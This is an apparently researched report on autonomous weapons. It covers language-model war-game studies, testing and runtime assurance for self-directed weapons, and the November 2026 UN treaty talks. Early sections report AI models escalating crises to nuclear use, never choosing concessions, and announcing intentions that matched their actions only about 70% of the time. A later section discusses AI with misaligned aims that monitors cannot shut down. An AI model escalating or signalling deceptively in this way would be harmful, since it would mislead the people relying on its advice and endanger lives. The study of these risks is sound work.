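Yuna Wong, the report's first author, says in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the team had wondered whether machines might fight only each other while nobody much cared. Instead, the machines escalated in ways the players did not expect and could not manage, and the conflict became much more heated once people were killed. The report attributes some of the unintended escalation to the autonomous systems' speed. To show resolve, players also changed how much autonomy their weapons had.

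The game was exploratory, and its designers had to assume how future weapons would behave. A single game like this can show how escalation might happen, but not how likely it is.

### Language models as national leaders

More recent studies replace the human players with language models. The first large one, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), simulated eight countries interacting over 14 turns, each representing a day. The same model ran all eight countries in each simulation, and the team tried five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. Each turn, a country could send messages and choose up to three of 27 actions, which ranged from trade talks to a nuclear attack. Another model then described the consequences. The simulations began with an invasion, a cyber attack or no conflict.

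All five models escalated in some form, often suddenly, and most did so even when the simulation began peacefully. They tended to start arms races, and in rare cases a simulated country used nuclear weapons. One of the five, GPT-4-Base, had not been trained to follow instructions or avoid harm, so Rivera and colleagues reported its results separately.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested newer models in longer crises between two nuclear powers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games, six for each pair of models and one for each model against itself. Every turn, each side announced its intentions, then chose one of 30 actions without knowing the other's choice. Occasionally the software replaced an action with a more aggressive one to represent an accident, and only the side that made the move knew it was unintended.

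At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and 76% reached the threat of an all-out nuclear attack. Eight of the 30 actions were concessions, from a minor one to surrender, and no model chose any of them. The opponent reduced its level of force after only 25% of nuclear threats and attacks.

All-out nuclear war occurred three times in the simulated games. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice by accident after choosing extreme actions that fell just short of it. In one of those two games, GPT-5.2 had ordered nuclear strikes that it described as "strictly limited" to military targets, and the accident rule turned them into total war. The model lost control of an entire simulated war, although its own choices had already brought the conflict close to that point.

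GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne cautions that only certain scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference.

The largest test of newer models uses single questions instead of games. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) put 9,514 prompts to eight models, five times each, in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, a study by a Washington think tank and the AI company Scale AI. In the crisis scenarios, the Chinese models ERNIE and GLM chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8% and 23% of their answers, respectively. Almost all of these answers were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose to use nuclear weapons most often, in 1.9% of its answers, but also chose not to escalate more often than any other model.

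These rates look far lower than Payne's, but part of the gap comes from repetition. The two sides in Payne's games made about 31 decisions per game. A model that chose nuclear use 1.9% of the time, independently each time, would have a 45% chance of doing so at least once in 31 decisions. The rest could come from the scenarios, the models or the way a crisis builds from turn to turn.

All five answers were the same for only 43% of the crisis prompts. Two headquarters that use the same model might therefore receive different advice about the same crisis, but over many crises their advice would share the model's general tendencies, including any flaws. Developers have since replaced the leading models in both studies, so the exact rates may be out of date.

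### Comparisons with human players

Payne's tournament had no human players, so it can't show whether people would have done better under the same rules. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared national security experts with simulated players in the same two-move crisis between the United States and China, with 21 possible actions. The experts and the models agreed on about half of the actions. According to Payne, the models were significantly more aggressive overall.

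How aggressive the models were depended on the instructions, including whether the researchers asked a model to write out a discussion among the players or only to state the team's decision. The simulated discussions contained little real exchange between players, and the models could not reproduce the effect of a player's background or preferences.

Rivera and colleagues note that older research also found war games with heavy computer automation were more likely to end in nuclear use. One explanation is that computer models do not fully account for the death and suffering war causes. That explanation is older than language models, so training on human text may not be the only reason machines escalate.

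### Do these games predict anything?

The models that played the leaders had no lives or families at risk, and Payne suggests that the human reluctance to use nuclear weapons may depend partly on fear. The same objection applies to war games with human players, who are also in no danger, but people can at least imagine the consequences for themselves.

The rules of a game may also produce the escalation. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a few runs of a game in which AI played both sides of a border crisis between two nuclear-armed countries. The players could write their own moves and set their own aims, and they avoided war, even after the researchers gave one country new tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear strikes began only when the researchers told that country to settle the dispute on its own terms.

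League and Dawson, of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, suspect that the instruction to win matters more than any tendency in the model. They say they can't be sure, because their game also differed from Payne's in letting players write their own moves. A few hundred runs that vary one factor at a time could settle much of the question. Even if they are right, the finding is only partly reassuring, since a government in a crisis might well tell its planning software to settle a dispute on the government's terms.

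The strongest objection is that no state is known to have given a language model authority to launch nuclear weapons, and seven of the nine nuclear powers have said in some form that people will keep that decision. Payne writes that nobody proposes otherwise. The games are therefore poor forecasts of a machine starting a nuclear war. They are more relevant to the advice models might give in headquarters, where armies already use them to draft plans and rank targets. A leader choosing among three options has less room for restraint if a model has already ruled out every concession.

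### Hotlines, pauses and agreed signals

A hotline lets leaders tell each other that an attack was an accident, but it is most useful when they have time to talk. If two autonomous forces respond to each other every ten seconds, each time with a strike 1.2 times as large as the last, they will launch 30 more strikes during a five-minute call. The final strike would be about 237 times as large as the last one before the call, provided neither side ran out of weapons first.

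The other difficulty is trust. In September 1983, Soviet computers reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, thought a real attack would involve far more than five, and reported a malfunction. He was right, because the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for missiles. Scharre notes that Soviet leaders could have called Washington on the hotline, but the American government would have denied launching missiles whether or not it had.

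Scharre concludes that armies must build their own safeguards because a war has no regulator. To deal with speed, for example, a force could program its weapons to pause and wait for a person whenever strikes reach twice the planned level. If each response were 1.2 times as large as the strike before it, the weapons would pause after four responses, very early in the exchange.

A one-sided pause can work if the enemy's software is also only reacting, because that software then has nothing to react to. But it could be disastrous against an enemy who planned the attack and knows when the weapons will stop. Commanders may not be able to tell which they face. A partial pause reduces the risk by stopping attacks on enemy territory while defences keep shooting down incoming missiles. It would also limit the damage from a shared flaw in the attacking weapons, without needing the enemy's agreement.

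Agreed signals could help each side distinguish an accident from an attack, but only if they are hard to fake. In Payne's games, the models' announcements matched their actions only about 70% of the time. RAND expects machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals of de-escalation. An enemy can see drones turn back but cannot see a change in their software settings. If the drones no longer obey, their owner could send the enemy their positions and invite it to shoot them down. The message would be believable because the owner would lose the drones and reveal something about how they operate.

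## How engineers test and limit self-directed weapons

Engineers can test a weapon before it goes into service, and they can build in limits that hold even when the rest of its software fails. Testing alone cannot show that a self-directed weapon is safe, because demonstrating a low failure rate takes thousands of realistic trials. Limits can cap the harm when the weapon mistakes a tractor for a tank, but they don't make it better at telling the two apart.

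### Too many situations to test

Suppose engineers want to test the drone over the valley in five kinds of weather, four levels of light, four seasons and six types of terrain. They also want to try ten types of target, three degrees of camouflage and five arrangements of nearby civilians. That makes 72,000 combinations (5 × 4 × 4 × 6 × 10 × 3 × 5). At 20 trials a day, testing each one once would take almost ten years. Adding four levels of radio quality would raise that to almost forty years.

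Engineers can save time by choosing trials that together cover every pair of conditions, such as snow with a camouflaged target. This can take fewer than a hundred trials, but they may miss a failure that occurs only when snow, camouflage and a low sun coincide. A simulator can run every combination, but its results depend on how realistically its programmers modeled conditions such as snow. Gaps in testing matter more in war than in most engineering because an enemy has a reason to look for the conditions that testers left out.

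These tests matter more when a weapon uses machine learning. In ordinary software, engineers traditionally trace each requirement to the code that meets it. *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), the UK Ministry of Defence's rules for military AI, acknowledges that this tracing often fails when software learns from data. The ministry says testers can still measure a system's overall risk, even if nobody can explain an individual decision. But the US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* describes comprehensive testing as challenging for many AI components, with methods and tools still emerging.

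Any change to the software also makes earlier test results less reliable. If engineers train a network to recognise a new model of tank, they alter the same internal numbers it uses to recognise buses. The British rules therefore require testers to check old behaviours as well as new ones after an update. A weapon that keeps learning in service is harder still to test, because it gradually becomes different from the version that passed.

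### What a clean test record proves

If a weapon fails in a share *p* of trials, the chance of *n* trials in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually look for the highest failure rate that would still produce such a record 5% of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives this upper limit:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
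|---|---|
| 6 | 39% |
| 25 | 11% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The US Navy's underwater vehicle responded correctly in all 25 simulated trials and all six trials in Chesapeake Bay. Those results are consistent with a true failure rate as high as 11% in the simulator and 39% in the bay. The real rates may be far lower, but there were too few trials to show that. Even a 0.1% failure rate would mean an average of one failure a day for an army that launches 1,000 drones daily. To support a claim that the rate is no higher than 0.1%, engineers need about 3,000 trials without a failure, or about 4,700 if one failure occurs.

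The formula assumes that trials are independent and resemble the missions the weapon will fly. Real trials rarely meet either condition. Thirty flights over one test range on the same sunny afternoon largely repeat the same trial, so they provide much less evidence than thirty independent trials would. If every flight takes place in clear weather, the results set no upper limit on the failure rate in fog. Testers also have to notice each failure. A drone that hits the right tank after mistaking it for a truck will probably count as a success.

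Spreading the trials over more conditions helps, but it leaves fewer trials for each condition. If engineers divide 3,000 failure-free trials equally among 20 kinds of terrain and weather, each kind gets 150, and the upper limit on the failure rate for any one kind is 2%.

### Following one order around the control loop

Trials on a range mostly test the machine, but the machine, its operators and their commanders can also fail together. To look for such failures, engineers use Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method that safety-critical industries have applied for decades. Its premise is that an accident is a failure to keep a system within safe bounds, which can happen even when every component works as its designers intended (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025, *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*).

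Analysts start with the losses they want to prevent, such as civilian deaths, and the hazards that could lead to them, such as a drone diving at a radar with a bus beside it. Next they diagram the whole system as a set of control loops. *A Systems Approach for Eliciting Mission-Centric Security Requirements* (2017) describes three levels of control for an uncrewed reconnaissance aircraft. The mission planner sets a flight plan, the operator orders turns, and the aircraft carries them out. Orders pass down through these levels and reports come back up.

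The analysts then consider how each order could be unsafe. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) lists four ways, and the table shows them for the supervisor's order to abort an attack in the valley.

| How the order is unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | A bus stops beside the radar and the supervisor lets the attack continue |
| Giving it creates a hazard | The drone breaks off and flies to its disposal point, where refugees have set up camp |
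| It comes at the wrong time | The drone can no longer pull out of its dive |
| It lasts for the wrong time | The drone holds off for 60 seconds, then resumes while the bus is still there |

For each entry, the analysts look for causes. The supervisor might let the attack continue because the latest picture is ten minutes old, because the screen shows only a radar symbol, or because another drone needs attention. The commander might also have said that only headquarters may cancel an attack. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes a second group of causes, in which somebody gives the right order but the system doesn't carry it out, for example because the link has failed.

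Engineers turn these causes into requirements. The drone must not dive until the supervisor has received a picture less than five seconds old. The screen must show everything within 50 metres of the target. No supervisor may watch more than one drone in its final approach. The last requirement concerns staffing, and engineers who tested only the drone would probably have missed it.

The same questions might have exposed the hazard in Hawley's account of the F/A-18 shootdown, where an order meant only to ready the launchers also released a missile, though such a hazard is much easier to see after the accident. Analysts find only the hazards they think of, and the method doesn't produce a failure rate. Barrett and colleagues also limit their version to simple control systems in operation and leave systems with several AI agents to later work, so it offers little help with swarms yet.

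### A simple program that overrides a complex one

Runtime assurance is a way to limit software that nobody can check completely. Engineers place a simple, verified program between the complex software and the controls. When the weapon nears a set limit, this program takes over and performs a backup manoeuvre. According to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), a tutorial on the method, techniques for verifying new kinds of control software have tended to arrive years or decades after the software itself. Runtime assurance lets engineers concentrate on verifying the small program and its backup manoeuvre.

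Suppose the drone must stay inside the valley, and its backup manoeuvre is a level turn away from the boundary. Many times a second, the monitor goes through the same steps:

1. It receives a command from the main software, such as "fly straight on".
2. It computes the path the drone would take if it started the backup turn now.
3. It finds the point on that path closest to the boundary, and the distance left there is the safety margin.
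4. If the margin is ample, it passes the command on unchanged. If the margin is nearly gone, it orders the turn.

The monitor needs to look ahead because a drone cannot stop in mid-air. In a level turn, the radius is:

*R* = *v*² / (*g* tan *φ*)

Here *v* is the speed, *g* is the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 metres per second squared) and *φ* is the bank angle. At 30 metres per second and a bank of 45 degrees, the turning radius is about 92 metres, so a drone flying straight at the boundary must start turning at least that far away. At twice the speed, it needs about 367 metres.

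Some monitors switch abruptly from the main software to the backup. Others blend the two, using a number λ (lambda) between 0 and 1:

command = (1 − λ) × main software's command + λ × backup command

Suppose the main software commands a roll of 20 degrees per second towards the boundary and the backup commands 20 degrees per second away from it. If λ is 0.75, the drone rolls away at 10 degrees per second. As the drone nears the boundary, λ rises towards 1 and the main software has less and less effect.

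*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of a blending system on a modified F-16 fighter. During five flights in September 2024, a pilot tried to fly through a virtual fence, climb above 22,700 feet, descend below 18,700 feet and exceed 4 g, or four times the force of gravity. The system completed all 14 test points, and the aircraft never crossed the fence or the altitude limits.

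The aircraft exceeded the g limit by fractions of a g because the system relied on a simplified model of how the aircraft's controls respond. It also bobbed up and down while the pilot pushed against the altitude limits. Giving the pilot less authority near a limit could reduce the bobbing, but Singletary and colleagues had decided that the pilot should keep some. The system also tended to intervene well before the aircraft reached the altitude floor, which wasted usable airspace.

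This is good evidence that the method works on a fast, heavy aircraft. Fourteen independent trials without a failure would still be consistent with a failure rate of up to 19%, though each trial is much harsher than a normal flight when the pilot deliberately tries to exceed the limits. The system supervised a human pilot, not an AI, and Singletary runs a company that develops such safeguards.

The g overshoots point to a general weakness in the monitor, whose guarantee depends on its model of the aircraft. If the drone in the valley has a 10-metre-per-second wind behind it and the model assumes still air, a turn that starts at the last permitted moment will take it about 50 metres past the boundary. Engineers can add a margin for wind, but the drone will then have less of the valley to fly in.

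Runtime assurance can keep a drone out of a neutral country's airspace or stop it from flying into a hillside on its map, but it cannot detect whether the drone is about to attack the wrong vehicle. The monitor can enforce only limits that engineers can define using something it measures, such as position, height, speed or time, and no instrument measures whether a person is a civilian. Engineers could add a second recognition program as a check, but that program would be as hard to verify as the first.

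The method also needs a safe backup action. An aircraft can turn away, but a drone half a second from impact has no safe manoeuvre left, so the monitor has to make its checks before the dive. The monitor can also cause accidents, for instance by ordering a turn into another aircraft. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) therefore analyses a neural network and its monitor together, using the same kind of hazard analysis that was applied to the abort order.

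### Limits set before launch

The British rules require project teams to constrain an AI system's behaviour so that they can estimate its risks more accurately. The rules mention limits on place, time and function. For a weapon, the functional limits include what it may attack and how often. The table shows what each limit can do if it works.

| Limit | What it prevents | What it cannot prevent |
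|---|---|---|
| Area | Attacks outside the boundary | An attack on a bus inside it |
| Duration | Attacks long after the commander's information has gone out of date | A wrong attack in the first minute |
| Type of target | Attacks on anything the software labels as another type | An attack on a tractor that it labels as a tank |
| Number of attacks | A long series of wrong attacks | The first wrong attack |
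| Expiring permission | Further attacks when nobody can get a stop order through | Attacks before the permission expires |
| Self-deactivation | An explosion when somebody finds a lost weapon weeks later | Harm while the weapon is still live |

A limit on the number of attacks is particularly useful when many weapons share a flaw. If 200 faulty drones with four missiles each may attack only once before a person renews their permission, they can make at most 200 wrong attacks instead of 800. A lower limit for the whole group, such as 20 attacks, would prevent more harm but would require the drones to keep a shared count, which they can't do reliably if they can't communicate. A commander could avoid this problem by giving permission to only 20 drones at a time.

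With expiring permission, a weapon must stop attacking unless its supervisor renews the permission, whereas a supervised weapon usually goes ahead unless the supervisor intervenes. For example, a drone might be allowed to attack for 20 minutes before it needs a new signal. If the link fails, the drone stops attacking within 20 minutes even though nobody can reach it. A shorter period limits the harm more, but it also lets jamming end the mission sooner.

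Self-deactivation makes a weapon harmless, for instance by letting the battery that powers its fuse run down. It works best when it doesn't depend on the main computer, which may be the part that has failed. If a software timer and a draining battery each fail to disarm the weapon on time once in 100 uses, both will fail only once in 10,000 uses, provided that the failures are independent.

Limits also make testing easier. If the drone may attack only one type of target, in one type of terrain and in one season, the 72,000 combinations shrink to 300. Engineers could test each one ten times in 3,000 trials. The results would apply only within those limits, so a commander who later sent the drone into a town in winter would be using it in untested conditions.

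### Official rules and the people who apply them

Britain has some of the most detailed public rules. Besides limits and retesting, they require a hazard analysis, separate data for training and verification, and proof that a system behaves safely in conditions its designers did not plan for. Once it is in service, users must monitor its performance and whether its surroundings still match the approved conditions, and take it out of use if its behaviour goes beyond acceptable bounds. A drone without a radio link will be hard to monitor because it reports neither its performance nor its surroundings.

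The ministry describes the rules as in many ways an "ideal end state", since many of the supporting tools are still in development. A project that can't comply may adapt the rules after assessing the added risk. In June 2026, Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow identified eight difficulties in applying the rules, including how to manage evidence and how people and AI interact, according to PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026) says that recent British reforms have made buying faster but have not necessarily addressed what is unusual about AI.

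The United States has also issued detailed guidance. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets procedures for testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems under operational conditions, and the department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers tests during development. But such guidance does not always reach the people who buy the weapons. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) concludes that controls for AI often exist in principle but are missing from the documents that software programmes follow day to day. Officials who do not already know what to ask for may then end up relying on the contractor's own methods.

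The Pentagon also has far fewer people to check the results. Its independent testing office, the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, already lacked suitable facilities, tools and expertise for technologies such as AI, according to the office's annual review, as reported in *Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare* (Bertuca, 2025). In May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office to cut its civilian posts from 126 to 30, according to *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Defense News, 2026). His memo projected savings of $300 million a year.

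*Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), by the US Congress's watchdog, GAO, examined the effects. By February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 programmes on a fast-track route into service. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) describes staff who now cover more programmes or unfamiliar kinds of warfare, and warns that troops could receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls". Staff also told GAO that the armed services might use the fast-track route to avoid some required tests.

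These findings cover all kinds of weapons, and GAO did not identify an autonomous weapon that failed because of the cuts. But independent testers matter more for self-directed weapons than for rifles, because a buyer cannot easily tell from a demonstration how a self-directed weapon will behave in other conditions.

### Is this ordinary safety engineering?

Supporters of self-directed weapons can point out that these methods are ordinary. Engineers test aircraft in a tiny fraction of the situations they will meet, add safeguards for the rest and learn from accidents. The British rules treat governance similarly, stating that established responsibilities for software "do not change simply because the software includes AI". If engineers can keep a jet within an altitude limit even when its pilot tries to break it, they can presumably keep a drone inside a valley.

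Critics reply that wars reward armies for fielding weapons early and make failures hard to see. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, develop this argument for civil wars, proxy wars and other conflicts short of war between great powers. They hypothesise that time pressure and scarce resources lead the people fighting such wars to deploy AI whose aims don't fully match their own. They also hypothesise that exhausted governments give these systems more information and authority because they lack staff.

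Their third hypothesis concerns what happens after a failure. Monitors may get no reliable information from a war zone. If they do learn of a failure, they may be unable to tell whether the AI caused it. Even if they can, there may be nobody with the access or authority to shut the system down. Kempkey and colleagues also expect failures to arise from interactions between AI systems that each work properly, which would be especially hard to trace.

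Kempkey and colleagues call this the most speculative part of their paper and do not try to estimate the risk. All three hypotheses assume that the parties to smaller wars will obtain highly capable AI. The argument about early deployment also assumes that safety measures reduce speed or performance, and that leaders fear defeat more than an unreliable weapon. The researchers acknowledge that the opposite could happen. Commanders may avoid unpredictable weapons because a failure in battle has such serious consequences, and satellite images and AI monitoring may make war zones easier to observe.

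Evidence from current weapons supports parts of the argument. The drones near Bakhmut sent back no video, and most of the evidence about the one in Zaporizhzhia went to Ukrainian investigators instead of the engineers who could have fixed the drone. But both cases involve simple weapons that may have erred, and neither shows an AI with aims of its own. The cuts at the Pentagon's testing office show that a great power can also weaken its checks while trying to field weapons faster.

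Frequent wartime updates limit how much even careful engineers can test each version of the software. A team that releases new software every two weeks and runs 20 trials each working day gets 200 trials per version. If all of them succeed, the upper limit on the failure rate is still 1.5%. The team can reuse some earlier evidence for parts of the software that have not changed, such as the program that enforces the boundary, but much less for a recognition network that it has just retrained.

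Combat could in principle supply the missing trials, since an army that launches 1,000 drones a day would reach 3,000 launches in three days. But the launches would count as evidence only if someone recorded what each drone attacked and sent the records to the engineers.

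## How states define an uncontrollable weapon and what they have agreed

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. States have discussed the subject since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty with 128 parties and a separate protocol for each type of weapon it restricts. In November 2026 they agreed to write a document on autonomous weapons by 2028, but left open whether it would be legally binding. For much of the period since 2014 they disagreed about what an autonomous weapon is, and some governments used definitions so narrow that no army owned a weapon that met them.

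### From the broadest definition to the most demanding

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, uses one of the broadest definitions. The ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* defines autonomous weapons as those that "select and apply force to targets without human intervention". The weapon doesn't have to learn, plan or understand anything, so the Harpy and a Patriot battery in automatic mode both count. The American directive defines autonomous weapons in nearly the same way.

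Britain used to set a much higher bar for calling a system autonomous. In a 2011 doctrine note on unmanned aircraft, the Ministry of Defence defined an autonomous system as "capable of understanding higher level intent and direction". It classed a machine that only followed rules, without a human level of understanding of its situation, as "automated". The ministry also asked in the note whether the world had already begun "an incremental and involuntary journey towards a Terminator-like reality". In 2018 a House of Lords committee found the definition out of step with those of most other governments and urged ministers to change it.

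France told the UN talks in 2016 that an autonomous weapon implied a "total absence of human supervision". Its later submissions describe a fully autonomous weapon as one that could set its own objectives, or alter its program or mission without human approval. This is close to goal reasoning with no commander involved.

China's 2018 paper for the talks lists five traits of lethal autonomous weapons. The weapon is lethal, no human intervenes during the whole task, and "once started there is no way to terminate the device". It also kills regardless of conditions and targets, and learns from its surroundings in ways that exceed human expectations. The paper is usually read as requiring all five traits for a weapon to fit the definition. In 2022 China used the same list to describe "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, and called others acceptable if people could suspend them at any time.

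The table applies these definitions, and the one the UN expert group adopted in September 2026, to five weapons, the last two of which are imaginary.

| Weapon | Red Cross | UN experts, 2026 | France, recent | Britain, 2011 | China, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar-hunting drone with no radio link | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Patriot in automatic mode | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Drone with no link whose rules let it attack a generator truck instead of the radar | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
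| Weapon that understands orders as a person would, picks targets and obeys a recall | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Weapon that understands intent, rewrites its mission, kills indiscriminately, keeps learning and cannot be stopped | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Banning a weapon nobody has

If states banned only what China described in 2018, they would permit the first four weapons in the table, including the two that armies already use. A manufacturer could stay within the law by fitting an off switch, even one that no supervisor could reach in time. A government could promise never to build autonomous weapons while buying thousands of drones that pick their own targets.

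The demanding definitions have a serious defence, because they describe weapons that people could not correct or stop, whereas the ICRC's definition covers many machines whose main danger is ordinary error. Navies would not give up the automatic guns they use against missiles, so a ban that included them would fail. States have also banned a weapon before anyone used it. They adopted a protocol against blinding lasers in 1995, and 111 states had joined it by May 2026.

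The comparison with blinding lasers is limited. States defined the forbidden laser as one designed to blind people permanently, so an engineer could tell whether a device was legal. Nobody can test in advance whether a weapon will learn in ways that exceed human expectations, and no army would describe its own weapon as unstoppable.

A narrow ban does less harm when broader rules accompany it than when a government offers it as the only law. In 2022, France, Germany and several other European countries proposed banning weapons outside human control and restricting other autonomous weapons. France's definition therefore covers only the weapons it would ban, not all those it would regulate.

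### How "meaningful human control" entered the talks

Article 36, a small British campaign group, proposed the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, in a response to British policy. The group is named after the rule that obliges states to review the legality of new weapons. Many delegations adopted the phrase when UN talks began the next year. They could use it to agree that human control mattered before settling how much control was needed, or at what point in an attack.

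In 2019 the CCW's parties endorsed eleven guiding principles, the first text they all accepted, which did not include the phrase. Under the principles, people remain responsible for the use of weapons because accountability cannot pass to machines. On control, the principles refer to "human-machine interaction", which may take various forms at various stages of a weapon's life. That wording covers an officer who approves each shot, and it might also cover an engineer who set the limits two years earlier.

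In May 2021 the ICRC asked states to ban two kinds of autonomous weapon and restrict the others by target, duration, area and supervision. JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) describes the first kind as an unpredictable weapon, whose design or use prevents its operator from foreseeing the outcome of using force. The second is any autonomous weapon aimed at people, which an ICRC expert said reduces human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations".

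Only the first ban is mainly about control. A drone that reliably hit every soldier in a trench and nobody else would be predictable, but the second ban would still forbid it. The first ban is harder to draft because predictability comes in degrees. States would need to decide how much uncertainty to allow, and the ICRC's proposal sets no numerical limit.

In December 2021, the CCW's five-yearly review conference agreed only to continue talks (Al Arabiya, *UN talks adjourn without deal to regulate killer robots*, 2021).

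### Votes in the General Assembly

The CCW works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. In 2023, supporters of a treaty turned to the UN General Assembly, which votes by majority. Austria and 43 co-sponsors tabled the first resolution on autonomous weapons, which stressed the urgency of the problem and asked the UN Secretary-General to collect states' views. The ICRC counts 164 states in favour, including the United States.

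The United States has since changed how it votes. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* describes two related resolutions from 2025. One, on military AI in general, passed a committee by 166 votes to 5. The other, on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems, passed by 115 to 8, with 44 abstentions.

On October 29, 2026, the same committee called on the CCW's parties to move on to negotiating an instrument on autonomous weapons. According to the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026), 163 states voted in favour, 5 voted against and 9 abstained. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained. Support was almost as high as in 2023, although the request was much stronger. Such resolutions are recommendations, so this one could not oblige the CCW to act.

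### What the experts agreed in September 2026

The CCW's expert group adopted its report on September 4, 2026, after meeting for 30 days over three years. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, had drafted a "rolling text" and revised it after each round of comments. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that support for using this text as the basis for negotiations grew from 42 states in September 2025 to more than 70 a year later.

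Delegations argued over the word "control" to the end. In March the draft required "context appropriate human judgment and control", according to a Reuters report carried by Al-Monitor (2026). The American delegation objected to "human control" and reportedly suggested "good faith human judgment and care" instead. Care is a duty that a person could fulfil before launch and still have no control over the weapon afterwards.

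The final report defines a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and other technology that can kill, and that can identify, select and attack targets without an operator's intervention. Nihon Jiji Shimbun notes an exception when the people planning or carrying out an attack determine the specific target and the timing. The drone over the valley falls outside the definition if its crew sends it against a particular radar at noon. If the crew picks the radar but leaves the timing to the drone, the exception doesn't seem to apply, though a lawyer could still argue that the drone never "selected" a target.

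The report also says that states should use these weapons under responsible human command and control. They should suitably limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the scale of an operation, and be able to deactivate the weapon where feasible. They should guard against biased data and automation bias. These measures match many of the limits engineers already build in, but "suitably" and "where feasible" let each army decide how strict to be.

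In den Bosch called the outcome "a monumental result" when he presented it to a preparatory meeting that month, according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been deleted. The ICRC later pointed out that the group had not agreed on any specific prohibition. A ban on unpredictable weapons had wide support but was dropped from the final text. Human Rights Watch still considered the report a sufficient foundation for negotiations in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026).

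The definition is probably the most useful thing states have agreed on, because governments that once talked about different machines now have one description that covers weapons in use. But it doesn't settle the facts of a particular case. In the months before the November conference, the UN and the ICRC could not confirm that anyone had ever used such a weapon, as Swissinfo reported, because reports of AI in a drone do not rule out human control.

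### The conference of November 2026

The CCW's seventh review conference opened in Geneva on Monday, November 16. Russia disputed the rights of observers (Arete News, *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty*, 2026) and blocked the agenda. The conference never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure.

Most states wanted a mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots said midway through the week that 98 states supported one, though JURIST describes the same 98 as "supporting or open to" negotiations. A bloc made up of Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted the protocol within a year. The United States wanted a non-binding document and five years to work on it.

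Most of what is known about the last night comes from *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). By Thursday evening, delegations had put square brackets, which mark disputed wording, around every operative part of a proposal for a protocol by 2028. On Friday afternoon, a new draft proposed a "framework protocol", a term that few in the room seemed to understand. During the night, supporters of a treaty gave up one phrase after another. The proposal became an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol", and then one with "binding and non-binding elements".

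At about two in the morning, the text on the screen was a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", and no longer promised a treaty. Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the other phrase was gone. The session ended just before five on Saturday, November 21, according to a Guardian report that Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) summarises.

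Delegates negotiated in private, and the final document doesn't identify who objected or why. Løvold is not a neutral source, since he works for Lex International, an organisation that wants binding rules. But Russia had publicly told the preparatory meeting in September that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and wanted the expert group to remain a forum for discussion. It was also rumoured among delegates that the Russian team had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations, which would explain why repeated concessions didn't change its position.

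### What the final text requires

The adopted document, which Nihon Jiji Shimbun compares with the earlier proposals, gives the expert group two more years.

| | What states would write | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| American proposal | Non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Proposal by the seven states | New protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
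| Proposal in the conference papers | New protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| Adopted text | Instrument "without prejudging its nature" | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

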